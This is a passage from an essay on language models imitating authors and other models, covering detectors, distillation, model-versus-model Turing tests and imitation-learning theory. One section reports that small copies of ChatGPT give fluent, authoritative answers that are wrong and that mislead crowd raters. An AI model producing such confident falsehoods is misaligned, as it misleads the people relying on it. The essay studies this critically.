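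|---|---|---|
| Topic only | 94.9% | 98.1% |
| Genre, audience and tone | 91.1% | 98.5% |
| The above and the themes | 86.1% | 99.2% |
| The above and the order of roles | 78.9% | 96.6% |
| Themes and the full outline | 23.6% | 98.9% |
| Full outline, with nothing to be added | 6.8% | 98.5% |

The last column shows that a long prompt alone does not make the content look human. The large drop in the middle column comes when the prompt begins to supply a person's actual points. When the prompt settled only the themes and structure, IdeaLens still flagged about four in five documents, so a moderately detailed brief did not remove the model's habits. However, the documents were mostly ordinary web pages, and the prompts did not ask the model to avoid its usual choices, so the experiment doesn't show what it could plan if asked to do so.

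Writing samples may help models imitate an author more than a brief does. When Epoch AI's models imitated named authors from five passages each, IdeaLens on average scored the results between the authors' real passages and texts written from a topic alone. The samples seem to have affected content as well as style, although the models may have reused subjects from the passages.

Richer descriptions of an author have had mixed results. In *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*, Wilkens (2026) generated chapters of fiction from invented author biographies and reports that some of the output fell within the range of human novels. That comparison used embeddings of whole documents, which combine plot with subject and wording. Wilkens also cites Roland and colleagues, who simulated 101 authors based on real people and found that the models reduced the differences between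 authors from the same group.

Fine-tuning on one author matters most for pastiche. The Díaz passage is weak evidence that such a model learns some of an author's habits in choosing content, but the passage's plot came from the real book. Wilkens describes a related result by Underwood and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on prose from an earlier period. Its output fooled simple automated judges but not human experts. To find out whether a fine-tuned model also plans stories as the author does, researchers would have to give it only a premise and compare many of its plots with the author's.

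Even if a detector could reliably tell where content came from, it would not show what the writer meant by it. In August 2026 Pangram flagged an opinion piece in the *Wall Street Journal* by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-written, and he replied that of course he had used AI. The editor, Paul Gigot, defended the piece as Druckenmiller's "genuine opinion", while IdeaLens estimated a 98% probability that its ideas came from AI. Gigot and IdeaLens could both be right, since Druckenmiller may have read a model's argument, agreed with it and published it because he wanted the Treasury to change course.

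## Models trained to imitate other models

When a model imitates another language model, researchers can ask the target model the same question twice and check its answers, so they can score the imitator's style and ability separately. They can't do this with Kafka, who can't write a second ending to *Give It Up* for them to assess.

### Small models that sounded like ChatGPT

In early 2023 several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers. The makers of one, Vicuna, claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality, and some people in the industry concluded that OpenAI would soon lose its advantage. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested these claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training their own imitation models. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of Meta's open model LLaMA, ranging from 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters, on between 0.3 million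 and 150 million tokens of text, mainly conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted online.

About 70 crowd workers compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the copies' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. That figure includes ties, so it doesn't show that workers preferred the copies. A copy exactly as good as ChatGPT would also score 70% if workers rated 40% of the pairs as equal.

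On tests of general knowledge, programming and factual recall, the same copies did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes worse. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with answers in Wikipedia, the larger LLaMA scored 20 before training and 15 after it, while ChatGPT scored 31. The researchers also trained a copy on 6,000 short questions and answers of the same kind, written by ChatGPT, and it scored 27. The smaller LLaMA scored 17 before training, 10 after it, and 22 when trained on the short questions and answers.

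Format probably explains part of this pattern. The test requires a short, exact answer, so learning to write chatty paragraphs lowers a copy's score, while learning to reply in a few words raises it. Six thousand questions also can't have taught LLaMA many of the facts in the test. More likely, they taught it to produce facts it had already learned, which is how Gudibande and colleagues see fine-tuning in general. In their experiments, starting with a larger model helped much more than adding conversations to the training data.

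The conversations did change the copies' style. To find out how closely a copy could match ChatGPT, the researchers also compared two sets of ChatGPT's own answers to the same prompts.

| Compared with a ChatGPT answer | LLaMA | Copy, 150M tokens | ChatGPT again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Has a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
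| Authoritative tone, as rated by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

By these measures, the copy resembled ChatGPT nearly as much as ChatGPT resembled itself, which explains how it misled the crowd workers. One prompt asked how actor-critic algorithms, a family of methods for training AI by trial and error, improve on an older method called REINFORCE. ChatGPT and the copy both gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly right and the copy's was wrong throughout. For example, the copy's answer described standard REINFORCE as using a separate critic for each action, when REINFORCE has no critic. Anyone can see that an answer is fluent, confident and neatly laid out, but noticing such an error takes knowledge of the subject or time to look it up. The researchers had left programming prompts out of the comparison because crowd workers couldn't assess them reliably.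 They found the same trends when they used GPT-4 to judge the answers.

Imitation can even encourage confident mistakes. The training loss rewards a copy for reproducing ChatGPT's answer even when the copy lacks the relevant knowledge, so it learns to give plausible answers confidently in those cases. Gudibande and colleagues mention this as a possible reason not to imitate a better-informed model.

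### Imitating worked solutions

Imitation has since transferred ability that tests can measure. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1 to reason at length before answering, by rewarding it for correct results. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the team then fine-tuned six smaller open models on 800,000 samples of R1's output, most of them worked solutions that had reached the right answer. Training one model on another's output is called distillation. R1 was the teacher, and the smaller models were its students, which learned only by imitation, without rewards.

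DeepSeek did not publish the students' scores from before the training. As the nearest substitute, *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares the students with the ordinary instruction-following versions of the same models on six sets of reasoning problems, including arithmetic, syllogisms and everyday questions of cause and effect. The last column gives DeepSeek's own results on AIME 2024, a much harder mathematics competition for American school students.

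| Student | Six tasks, ordinary version | Six tasks, distilled | AIME 2024, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 69.3% | 77.7% | 28.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 81.3% | 89.2% | 55.5% |
| Llama 8B | 81.9% | 86.6% | 50.4% |
| Qwen 14B | 92.2% | 94.6% | 69.7% |
| Qwen 32B | 94.0% | 95.5% | 72.6% |
| Llama 70B | 95.3% | 96.4% | 70.0% |

The larger models had little room to improve on the six tasks. Imitation probably had a far greater effect on AIME, since an older model related to the 7B student scored 7.9% there and GPT-4o scored 9.3%. The 32B model scored 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it with rewards alone and 72.6% when it was trained to imitate R1.

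The gains were uneven. Average accuracy on syllogisms rose from 84% to 96%, but on everyday cause and effect it rose only from 65% to 67%, and three of the six students got worse. The smallest student solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o but scored 34% to GPT-4o's 50% on graduate-level science questions. So the students seem to have learned much more about how to work through a problem than about new facts, and Gudibande and colleagues' finding about factual knowledge still looks right.

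### Why the worked solutions helped

Suppose that Jack drives 37,000 miles every four months, and the question is how far he drives in nine years. A model trained on bare answers has to learn to jump from the question straight to 999,000. A worked solution first notes that a year has three four-month periods, then that Jack drives 111,000 miles a year, and then multiplies by nine. For a question x, steps s₁ to sₙ and an answer y, the student learns

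q(s₁, …, sₙ, y | x) = q(s₁ | x) · q(s₂ | x, s₁) ⋯ q(y | x, s₁, …, sₙ)

Each factor on the right is a fairly easy prediction, and the same steps work for other drivers and other distances.

Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, compared training on answers alone with training on reasoning, using three newer teachers (GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash). The companies that make these teachers show only summaries of the reasoning, so the students were trained on those. On primary-school word problems, a small student trained on answers alone scored 3.4%, and the same student trained on the summaries scored between 52% and 55%. Before any training it scored almost nothing, perhaps partly because it didn't put its answers in the expected form, so comparing the two trained versions is more informative. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), however, training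 on the original reasoning did better than training on answers on one of two benchmarks and worse on the other.

The student models were also better to begin with. For *s1* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a 32B Qwen model on 1,000 worked solutions from a Gemini model. It then solved 50% of the AIME problems, and 57% when they also controlled how long it reasoned. A thousand examples can't teach much mathematics, so the model must already have had most of what it needed. The number of parameters is only part of what made the students better, because R1's smallest student was the same size as the GPT-2 model that Gudibande and colleagues used.

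A weak student model can still fail as earlier imitation models did. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes small distilled models that repeat themselves and recheck every step without reaching an answer. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) cites evidence that small models struggle to learn from stronger reasoners' solutions, even when the solutions are correct.

### What the students copied

Models trained to imitate R1 also picked up its verbal habits. According to *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), distilled models express uncertainty and go back over earlier steps much more than models trained with rewards alone. Writing "wait" in the middle of a calculation is a mannerism, but it also makes the model likely to check the previous sentence in the next one. This style therefore contributes to the reasoning, unlike ChatGPT's bulleted lists.

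The students did less well at matching the length of their reasoning to the difficulty of the problem. Hu and colleagues compared the length of each model's reasoning with the time people took on the same problems. The correlation was 0.64 for R1, 0.53 for the ordinary versions of the students and 0.34 for the distilled ones. The students typically wrote about as much as R1 but distributed it differently across problems. Hu and colleagues call this superficial mimicry, which is too harsh, since the students' average accuracy rose from 86% to 90%. But their results show that a student can become more accurate without learning to match its reasoning to a problem's difficulty as well as its teacher does. *ReJump* (2025) likewise finds that distilled models inherit their teachers' exploring and checking along with their overthinking, which can help on a number puzzle and hurt on ordinary mathematics.

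A better score therefore can't show that a student model reasons like its teacher, as *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) also points out. The teacher's reasoning is often unavailable for comparison because many companies hide it or show only a summary.

Students can also pick up their teachers' attitudes. The models that Gudibande and colleagues trained to imitate ChatGPT produced less toxic text because they had picked up its habit of refusing. *Imprinting* (2026) finds that a teacher's leaning toward caution or pragmatism can pass to a student built on a different base model through correct answers to ordinary tasks. If Kimi K3 was trained on Claude's output, that would explain why the best detectors mistook its texts for Claude's.

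### A Turing test between models

In May 2026, Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues instructed models to impersonate one another, with no further training (*Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*). The imitated model was the judge. In about one trial in eight, it questioned another copy of itself, and in the rest it questioned a different model told to imitate it. The judge could ask up to 40 questions before deciding which one it was questioning. Nine models played every role against one another, for 2,160 trials in total.

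A judge's success rate is the average of the share of genuine copies it accepts and the share of imitators it rejects. An imitator passes if that rate is at most slightly above 50%. The published scores imply that judges on average accepted 84% of genuine copies and 63% of imitators, for a success rate of about 60%. Some judges barely distinguished the two. For example, GPT-5.4 rejected almost every candidate, including other copies of itself in 32 of 39 trials. It had probably seen little of its own writing in training.

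Mitropolsky and colleagues' main result is that a model's overall score, the average of its success as imitator and as judge, closely follows its general ability. Their ranking matches a widely used index of model capability, except that two pairs of adjacent models are swapped. The match depends on combining the two roles. In imitation alone, GPT-5.4 came first with 91%, and DeepSeek V3.2 finished ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which tops the index.

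Most judges asked both about style or identity and about substance, such as logic or science problems. The researchers then repeated some of the trials with an instruction to ignore style and identity and to set at least one substantive task. In a further version they also asked for difficult tasks. The effect was largest when Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge:

| Imitator of Claude Opus 4.6 | Caught, any questions | Caught, style excluded | Caught, style excluded and hard tasks |
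|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 4% | 20% |
| Qwen3 32B | 96% | 28% | 60% |
| Ministral 8B | 100% | 96% | 96% |

Opus still recognised copies of itself every time, so without the stylistic cues it was accepting nearly any competent model. Ministral, the weakest model in the group, presumably failed the tasks themselves. Harder tasks don't always help the judge. Gemini caught Qwen in 88% of trials with ordinary tasks and 60% with hard ones. Each percentage is based on 25 to 40 trials.

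More conversation helped the better judges. In a small experiment with a fixed number of questions, Claude's success against Gemini rose from 40% with one question to 90% with three or more. This supports Schwitzgebel's belief that experts would have caught the Dennett model in a longer conversation.

### How far the comparison with authors goes

An imitator can study another model without limit. In another version of the test, the imitator first interviewed a copy of the model it would impersonate. Gemini's imitation of Claude became almost impossible to detect, but some other imitations got worse. The researchers read transcripts of the failures and found that imitators had sometimes reduced the interview to a checklist and produced a caricature. GPT-4 may have done the same with its long list of Lovecraft's habits, although its exaggeration seems to have fooled readers.

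Researchers can ask a model the same question more than once and see how much its answers vary. Gudibande and colleagues did this with ChatGPT and found that their imitation model's answers were nearly as similar to ChatGPT's as ChatGPT's were to each other. Dennett answered each of his ten questions only once, so nobody knows how much his answers would have varied a week later, or how much of the difference between his answers and the model's was ordinary variation.

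Having correct answers to check against matters even more. With them, DeepSeek could discard R1's incorrect solutions before training and count how many problems the student models solved afterwards. A reader can check an imitation against Junot Díaz's slang or Dennett's published opinions, but there is no answer key for whether a scene should open on four dents in a carpet. People who judge literary imitations are therefore often in the same position as the crowd workers, who could see the style but couldn't verify much else.

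The worked solutions have no real equivalent in an author's books either. A novel is a complete demonstration of its author's wording, but it contains only the results of the author's decisions about what to tell, much like the bare answers in Allouah and colleagues' experiment. Drafts and notebooks record some of the steps, but few authors leave many of them. A model trained on Sigrid Nunez's novels can learn which details of a room she mentions, but the novels don't include the details she considered and left out.

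## What the cases show about style and intent

The main experiments differ in who judged the texts, what the judges compared, who decided what each text would say, and how the researchers got the model to imitate an author.

| Case | Judges | Comparison text | Who supplied the content | How the model was adapted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett quiz | 25 experts on Dennett | His own answers | The model | Fine-tuned GPT-3 | 51% correct (chance 20%) |
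| Ten poets | General readers | The poets' own poems | The model | One-line prompt | Just under 50% correct (chance 50%) |
| Lovecraft | Students who had not read him | His own passages | The researchers | Long expert prompt | 43% and 48% correct (chance 50%) |
| Fifty authors | Trained writers | Imitations by trained writers | The author, through an outline | Prompt with 20 excerpts | AI judged closer in style 29% of the time |
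| Thirty of the fifty | Trained writers | Imitations by trained writers | The author, through an outline | Fine-tuned GPT-4o | AI judged closer in style 74% of the time |
| Vara's novel | Seven people who knew her work | Her own drafts | Vara, through a summary | Fine-tuned model | Nobody more than half right |
| Hanania's essays | His online audience | His own essays | Hanania, through instructions | Prompt | 67% and 47% correct (chance 33%) |
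| Amazon reviewers | Style-embedding software | The reviewers' own reviews | The model | Prompt with three samples | Five of six models passed 0–3% of the time |
| Stories from a premise | Classifier without style features | Published stories | The model | No author imitated | 93.2 out of 100 |
| Copies of ChatGPT | Crowd workers | ChatGPT's own answers | The model | Fine-tuned small models | About 70% rated equal or better |

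Among judges who knew the author or had literary training, the most successful imitations came from fine-tuned models working from a living author's own material. Trained writers judged these imitations closer to the author's style than human ones, and none of Vara's seven readers picked out both of her passages. Giving a model the content was not enough. The prompted models in the fifty-author experiment were given the same kind of outline and usually lost, and most of Hanania's readers recognised his piece about the Senate candidate even though he had told the models what to argue.

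The Dennett quiz is the main exception, because the model had to decide what Dennett would think as well as how he would say it. Experts still chose its answers about half the time, and Schwitzgebel remarks in *DigiDan's "Mistake"* that it captured content better than style. No other experiment in the table required a model fine-tuned on one person's writing to invent the content. The Dennett experts probably did better than Vara's readers, which fits the idea that imitations are easier to detect when the model invents the content, but the reason may also be that GPT-3 was much weaker than its successors. Nobody appears to have fine-tuned a recent model on one author, given it only a question or a premise, and shown the results to people who know that author. The ten poets are a less troubling exception because, although ChatGPT invented the content of those poems too, most of the readers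 who mistook them for human work did not know the poets.

When wording no longer gives an imitation away, the clearest remaining signs are the choices left to the model. After people rewrote a model's stories in their own words, IdeaLens still recognised the plan in 34 of 50. Junot Díaz objected to slang the model had picked, and Claude's version of one of Hanania's essays contained a jibe about El Salvador that he had not asked for. In StoryScope, where models worked from a bare premise, Russell and colleagues found that 28% of human stories address the reader directly, compared with 7% of AI stories, and 29% name emotions outright, compared with 8%. Nobody had asked these models to disguise their wording, however, and wording is still the better clue in ordinary assistant prose like theirs.

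### Why training favours style

One possible explanation is the training loss. Suppose an author changed their mind late in life, and a model gives the new view a probability of 10%. When the model has to predict a 400-token answer in which the author states that view, the view adds −ln 0.1, or about 2.3 nats, to the loss (a nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms). This happens only once, at the words that reveal the view, because the rest of the answer follows from them. Averaged over the whole answer, the added loss is about 0.006 nats per token.

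Suppose another model gets the view right but the style slightly wrong, which adds 0.05 nats of loss per token. On average, it gives each token of the author's text about 5% less probability than a perfect imitator would. Over 400 tokens this adds up to 20 nats, nearly nine times the loss from getting the view wrong.

The gap widens over a whole body of work because style affects nearly every sentence, while changes of view are rare. Dennett's training texts came to about three million tokens, or 7,500 answers of this length. If ten of them stated a new view, correcting the model's opinion would reduce the total loss by 23 nats, while correcting the style error would reduce it by 150,000.

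The 10% may be the right prediction given the training texts. If the author states the new view in a tenth of the texts that discuss the question, 10% is the figure that minimises the loss. More training on the same texts would not raise it unless something in the input, such as a date, separated early texts from late ones. The Dennett model's answer about robots looks like this kind of failure, because it matched what Dennett had usually written but not what he wrote in 2022.

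This argument has limits, because even a small loss affects training, and large models do learn facts that appear only a few times. Content can also add a lot to the loss, since names and events are among the hardest words to predict. But much of that loss is irreducible, because someone reading the first page of a novel can't know who will die in the last chapter. The argument applies best to decisions that are rare and leave few traces, such as a change of mind or a detail left out. Opinions that an author repeats for decades are more like style, which could explain why a model trained on 15 books and 269 articles did well on Dennett's familiar positions.

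The design of the training examples also affects what a model can learn. If each passage x has one outline o, the loss on the passage splits in two:

−log q(x) = −log q(o) − log q(x | o)

The first term is the loss from predicting what the author chose to say, and the second is the loss from predicting the words once that is known. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained their models to write each excerpt from a description of it, so their training loss included only the second term. Fine-tuning therefore didn't penalise the models for failing to predict what Díaz would write about, although they could still learn smaller choices that the descriptions left out. The Dennett model started each piece from an empty prompt, so its loss included both terms. This difference in training may explain some of the difference between the cases.

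The remaining differences may not come from the loss alone. Other possible causes are post-training, inattentive readers, gaps in what books reveal about their authors, a limit of imitation as a method, and the way software picks words from a model's probabilities.

### Post-training and inattentive readers

Post-training is a good explanation for the prompted cases. When Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on novelists' work, detectors stopped flagging its output and trained readers changed their preference. This is indirect evidence for the explanation, because fine-tuning also gave the model far more of each author's text.

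The differences between companies' models support the same conclusion. The companies presumably train on much of the same human writing, so prediction alone should make their models fairly alike. Yet Desai and colleagues found recognisable habits in each company's texts, and several of these concern content. GPT's news articles often include statements of what is not being claimed, and invented people in Gemini's tend to have very common names. Plots differ too. Using only narrative features, the StoryScope classifier picked the right source out of six for 68% of stories, where guessing would give 17%. Gossip moved the plot in 64% of GPT's stories, compared with 44% to 55% for the other sources.

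The models in StoryScope also had much in common. Measured by narrative features, human stories were on average 1.6 times as far from a model's stories as two models' stories were from each other. Post-training could produce shared habits as well as separate ones, if every company rewards clear, helpful answers. But some of the separate habits might arise because the companies chose different training text, and the shared ones might arise because all the models fail to imitate human plots.

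Post-training cannot explain the Dennett results, because that version of GPT-3 had not been post-trained. Its answers still lacked Dennett's wit and did not reflect his late view on robots. These failures came from prediction, the training texts or sampling.

Inattentive reading explains why imitations pass. The ten-poet experiment is the best example, since a crude rule about rhyme and stanza form could tell apart most of the poems that readers confused. In the experiment with news and magazine articles, people who rarely used AI for writing did barely better than chance on texts that frequent users classified almost perfectly.

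Inattention is a less likely explanation in the fifty-author experiment. The trained readers wrote detailed reasons, agreed with one another fairly well, and rejected most of the prompted models' passages before choosing the fine-tuned model's, though they may have missed mistakes only a specialist would notice, such as Díaz's misplaced slang. Inattention also can't explain the distances Gupta and Ishihara measured, because they used software. They plotted the style embeddings of all the reviews and found that most models' imitations of a hundred different people clustered in their own regions, largely apart from the human reviews.

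### What an author's books leave out

A model trained on everything an author published may still lack information it needs, such as the details Sigrid Nunez considered and rejected. It also can't learn from Vara's earlier books what she will try next.

But human imitators lack the same information, and they often have less of the author's writing to learn from. The writers in the fifty-author experiment received twenty excerpts and lost to models that had trained on nearly all of an author's work.

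Sometimes a model has relevant information and does not use it. In their author-naming test, Desai and colleagues varied how long Claude Fable 5.2 reasoned before naming the Reddit user behind a comment. Between the lowest and highest settings, its success rose from 8% to 38% for users it had rated as a little familiar, but only from 88% to 89% for those it had rated as very familiar. The extra reasoning gave it no new text, so the information about the less familiar users must already have been in the model. An imitation written with little reasoning might also fall short because the model does not use information it has about the author.

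Training data still limits what the model can do. Fable named the author of 79% of comments in a C++ programming forum and 13% in a forum where people ask anthropologists questions. Desai and colleagues suggest that companies may include more programming forums in their training data because these help models write code. Naming an author is also easier than imitating one, since a single telltale habit can be enough to identify them.

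### Errors that build up

Researchers who train robots and game-playing programs by imitation have studied two problems that might also limit imitations of authors. The older problem is compounding error. Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that a learner's mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. A learner that errs with probability ε in situations the expert would encounter can make up to about T²ε mistakes over T steps.

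The square arises because the learner cannot undo its mistakes. If a driving program has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaving the road at each step and never finds its way back, it spends an average of half a step off the road over 100 steps and about 48 steps over 1,000. A journey ten times as long leads to nearly a hundred times as much time off the road, because an early mistake affects every later step. Ross and Bagnell proposed letting the learner take over from the expert gradually, so that it trains on situations its own actions have produced. They tested this on a racing game and on Mario Bros. The equivalent for a novelist would be to correct a model's drafts as it wrote them, so the method cannot be used with novelists who have died.

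The quadratic growth is not inevitable. For the logarithmic loss, Foster and colleagues found that the shortfall from a fully predictable expert is at most on the order of

R log|Π| / n

where R is the range of the total score, |Π| is the number of candidate models and n is the number of demonstrations. The length of the task does not appear. If the total score can itself grow with length, the shortfall grows in proportion to length but not to its square. For experts who sometimes choose at random, as writers seem to, the guarantees depend on further conditions. In a small test of language generation, the quality of the imitation was largely independent of length, although the results were less clean than for the physical control task and the video game.

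These guarantees assume that a model can match the expert exactly, which language models can't. Rohatgi and Block (2025) dropped that assumption in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* and studied how much worse the trained model can be than the best candidate. They found that for next-token prediction, this factor grows with the length of the sequence. A more robust version of the method limits the factor to roughly the sequence length, but no objective of this type can avoid the growth. In principle, the data contain enough information to do better, but this takes more computation.

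So under the theory, a pastiche could drift over a long book. But the theory explains little about the cases in the table, most of which used passages of under 500 words. The Dennett model's answer about robots took the wrong position in its first sentence, before any errors could build up. Errors are also easier to recover from in prose than in driving, because a writer can follow an odd sentence with a good one. Longer texts may be easier to detect, but that alone is poor evidence of drift, since they also give readers more text to judge. If a pastiche drifted, its last chapters would be less like the author's writing than its first.

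### Learning the wrong cause

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a second problem with the example of a car. A program learns to drive from video of a human driver. If the picture includes the dashboard, the program can see a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, and it may learn to brake when the light is on. This predicts the recordings extremely well. On the road it fails, because the light comes on only after someone has braked. A program that cannot see the dashboard has to attend to pedestrians and drives better.

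More information can improve a program's predictions and worsen its behaviour. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a realistic driving simulator, where showing a program the car's recent path made it better at predicting human driving but led to about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). The program had estimated p(A | X), the probability of an action given what it observes, when it needed p(A | do(X)), the probability of the action if someone set the observation by hand. For example, a lit brake light predicts that a human driver is braking, but switching it on would not make the driver brake.

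The problem is still open for robots. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a series of separate fixes, but no one has shown that any of them works on the other versions of the problem. It also notes that one group of researchers attributes the failures to feedback from the learner's own actions rather than to confused causes. In one version, the copycat problem, a program that can see its past actions learns simply to repeat the last one. A language model's input always includes its own earlier words, so using a mannerism once could make the model more likely to use it again.

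Something similar may happen with authors. Díaz uses a slang word because of who is speaking, where and when, but a model could predict the word correctly most of the time just by associating it with Díaz. Dennett liked to mention Rodney Brooks's robots when he discussed machines with beliefs. Asked about such machines, a model could learn to bring up Brooks and then answer "yes" without learning the reasoning that connected them. This is conjecture, because the experiments recorded only what the models wrote.

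The comparison with driving is imperfect in two ways. The true cause was in the picture the driving program received, but the program relied on the wrong part of it, whereas a writer's reasons are often not in the text at all. Also, relying on a wrong cause does little harm while circumstances stay the same, and they change little in a short pastiche on an author's usual subject. Errors should appear when the author takes up a new subject or changes their mind. *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023) looks forward to systems that model famous philosophers and answer questions the philosophers never considered. A system that had learned a philosopher's habits without the reasons behind them would be least reliable on such questions.

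De Haan and colleagues solve their problem either by putting the expert in chosen situations and observing the response, or by letting the program act and scoring the results. The Dennett quiz was in effect a small experiment of the first kind. The researchers asked Dennett about robots in 2022 and got an answer that a careful reader would have predicted wrongly from his books as a whole.

### Why averaging helps at chess and hurts in pastiche

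An imitator can sometimes outperform its source. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on the written moves of human chess games from the website Lichess, without any information about which moves were good. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1,000 and another only on games by players rated up to 1,300. Both models reached a rating of roughly 1,500, well above anyone they had imitated.

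The setting that made this possible was temperature. If p(y) is the probability a model gives to option y, the usual rule for sampling at temperature τ is

p_τ(y) = p(y)^(1/τ) / Σ p(y′)^(1/τ)

where the sum runs over all the options. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities stay as they are. As the temperature approaches 0, the most likely option wins every time.

Suppose three players each find the right move 60% of the time and otherwise make a blunder, different for each player. A model that imitates all three gives the right move a probability of 60% and each blunder about 13%. When sampled at temperature 1, it plays no better than they do. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a plain average of the players can never beat the best one. Near temperature 0, the model always plays the right move, because low temperature works as a majority vote in which mistakes that differ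 from player to player cancel out.

The benefit came mostly from large gains in a few positions. It also depended on variety among the players. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not outplay them, and Zhang and colleagues think this was because stronger players' moves vary less. They stress that the effect removes errors and is not evidence that a model can find ideas its experts could not.

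In pastiche, the equivalents of the chess players' blunders are the author's quirks, which the imitator is trying to reproduce. If the three players were instead three novelists who each used an ordinary word 60% of the time and otherwise a pet expression of their own, the same vote would pick the ordinary word every time, and all three pet expressions would disappear. The result may well read more smoothly than any of the originals. That could be one reason general readers preferred the prompted models' writing to the trained writers' on quality but not on style.

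Fine-tuning on one author removes the influence of the other two novelists, but a low temperature still makes that author's occasional habits and views rarer. At 0.7, the usual setting for the Dennett model and the one Gupta and Ishihara used throughout, a habit with a 40% probability against a single alternative falls only to 36%, while a view with a 10% probability falls to 4%. At 0.25, the lowest setting Strasser and colleagues tried, the 10% view would appear about once in 6,500 answers. These figures assume that the choice depends on one word, but they fit the impression that lower temperatures made the Dennett model blander.

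Sampling cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4's continuations of Kafka's story were repetitive even at a temperature of 1.

### Whether a text predictor can represent intent

A model could get an author's choices wrong because it represents the author's aims badly, or because it does not represent aims at all. In *Climbing towards NLU*, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and the intents people use them to convey, which are usually about something outside language. On their view, text contains only the expressions, so a model cannot learn how they relate to intents from text alone, however much it is trained on.

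In their best-known illustration, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in the messages without seeing what the messages refer to. It then cuts the cable and replies in place of one of the people. It can keep up small talk. But when the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus has no useful answer, because it does not know what bears and sticks are. Bender and Koller add that its earlier replies seemed meaningful because the person reading them gave them meaning.

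Andreas also starts from the fact that a model has only text to learn from, but argues that inferring a writer's aims helps the model predict what comes next. In the scene with the missing piano, a model that has inferred Tom's guilt can predict that he will keep talking about the traffic, which it could not do if it had detected only short sentences about tea.

The chess models provide some support for Andreas. Zhang and colleagues never showed them a board or told them the rules, but when they plotted a model's internal activity, games clustered by which side was winning and who was playing. The model had learned to track facts not written in the symbols it was predicting. Chess is a favourable case, however, because a list of moves completely determines the position, while a novel does not determine what its author was trying to do. A plot of internal activity also doesn't establish that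 the model uses what it tracks, and Kwon found a gap between tracking and use in three of six models.

The author-naming results are further evidence that models represent individual people. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer behind 78% of recent reviews for journals in the Nature group, working from one text at a time. But a model could identify a reviewer by research topic and favourite phrases without representing what that person wants.

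The dispute is partly about what should count as representing an intent. Andreas requires only that some internal state vary with the writer's aim and help predict what comes next. Bender and Koller require a link to the world beyond the text, so they could accept every result above and keep their conclusion. Their argument also applies only to systems trained purely on form. Many current models also learn from images or from rewards for correct answers, which arguably supplies some of the missing link, but no comparable reward exists for understanding why Nunez leaves a detail out.

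Readers' reactions to a finished page can rarely show whether a model has inferred an author's intent or only copied the style. When a trained reader praises the restraint of the fine-tuned model's Díaz passage, Andreas could say that the model had inferred what Díaz tends to hold back, and Bender and Koller could say that the reader had supplied the purpose, as the islander did with the octopus. A better test needs a situation in which an author's aims and habits lead to different sentences. The robot question came closest to this, and GPT-3 reproduced the habits.

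## How to test systems trained by imitation

How well a reader can tell an author's writing from an imitation depends on the reader's skill and on how much the two differ. That difference limits how accurate even a perfect reader can be.

### The best possible reader

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to decide whether to show a reader a passage by the author or one by the imitator. Whatever method the reader uses, some passages will lead to the answer "author". Call the set of those passages A. If the author's passages fall in A with probability P(A) and the imitator's with probability Q(A), the reader is right with probability

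½ P(A) + ½ [1 − Q(A)] = ½ + ½ [P(A) − Q(A)]

The best possible reader uses the set A with the largest gap P(A) − Q(A). This gap is the total variation distance D between the two sources, so the reader is right with probability 1/2 + D/2. D is 0 if each passage is as likely to be produced by one source as by the other, and 1 if the sources never produce the same passage. Training reduces a different measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

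To reach the limit, a reader would have to answer "author" whenever the author was more likely than the imitator to write that exact passage. Nobody knows those probabilities for a real author, so a real reader's score gives only a lower bound on D. This bound is the share of imitations the reader flags minus the share of genuine texts the reader wrongly flags.

The experiment with news and magazine articles shows how weak this bound can be. Readers who didn't use AI for writing flagged 57% of GPT-4o's articles and 52% of the human ones, which implies a D of at least 0.05. Frequent users read the same articles and flagged 93% of GPT-4o's and 3% of the human ones, which implies a D of at least 0.90. If only the first group had taken part, the two sources would have looked almost identical, even though a score at chance is compatible with any value of D.

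A low training loss does not guarantee a small D either, unless it is very close to its minimum. If K is the divergence between the author's passages and the model's, in nats per passage, then D is at most √(K/2). For this bound to guarantee that no reader could exceed 55% accuracy, K would have to be 0.02 or less, which is 0.00005 nats per token for a 400-token passage. The model with a slightly wrong style in the earlier example had a divergence of 0.05 nats per token, a thousand times as much, so its loss doesn't guarantee that its imitations are hard to detect, though they might be.

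### How small differences add up

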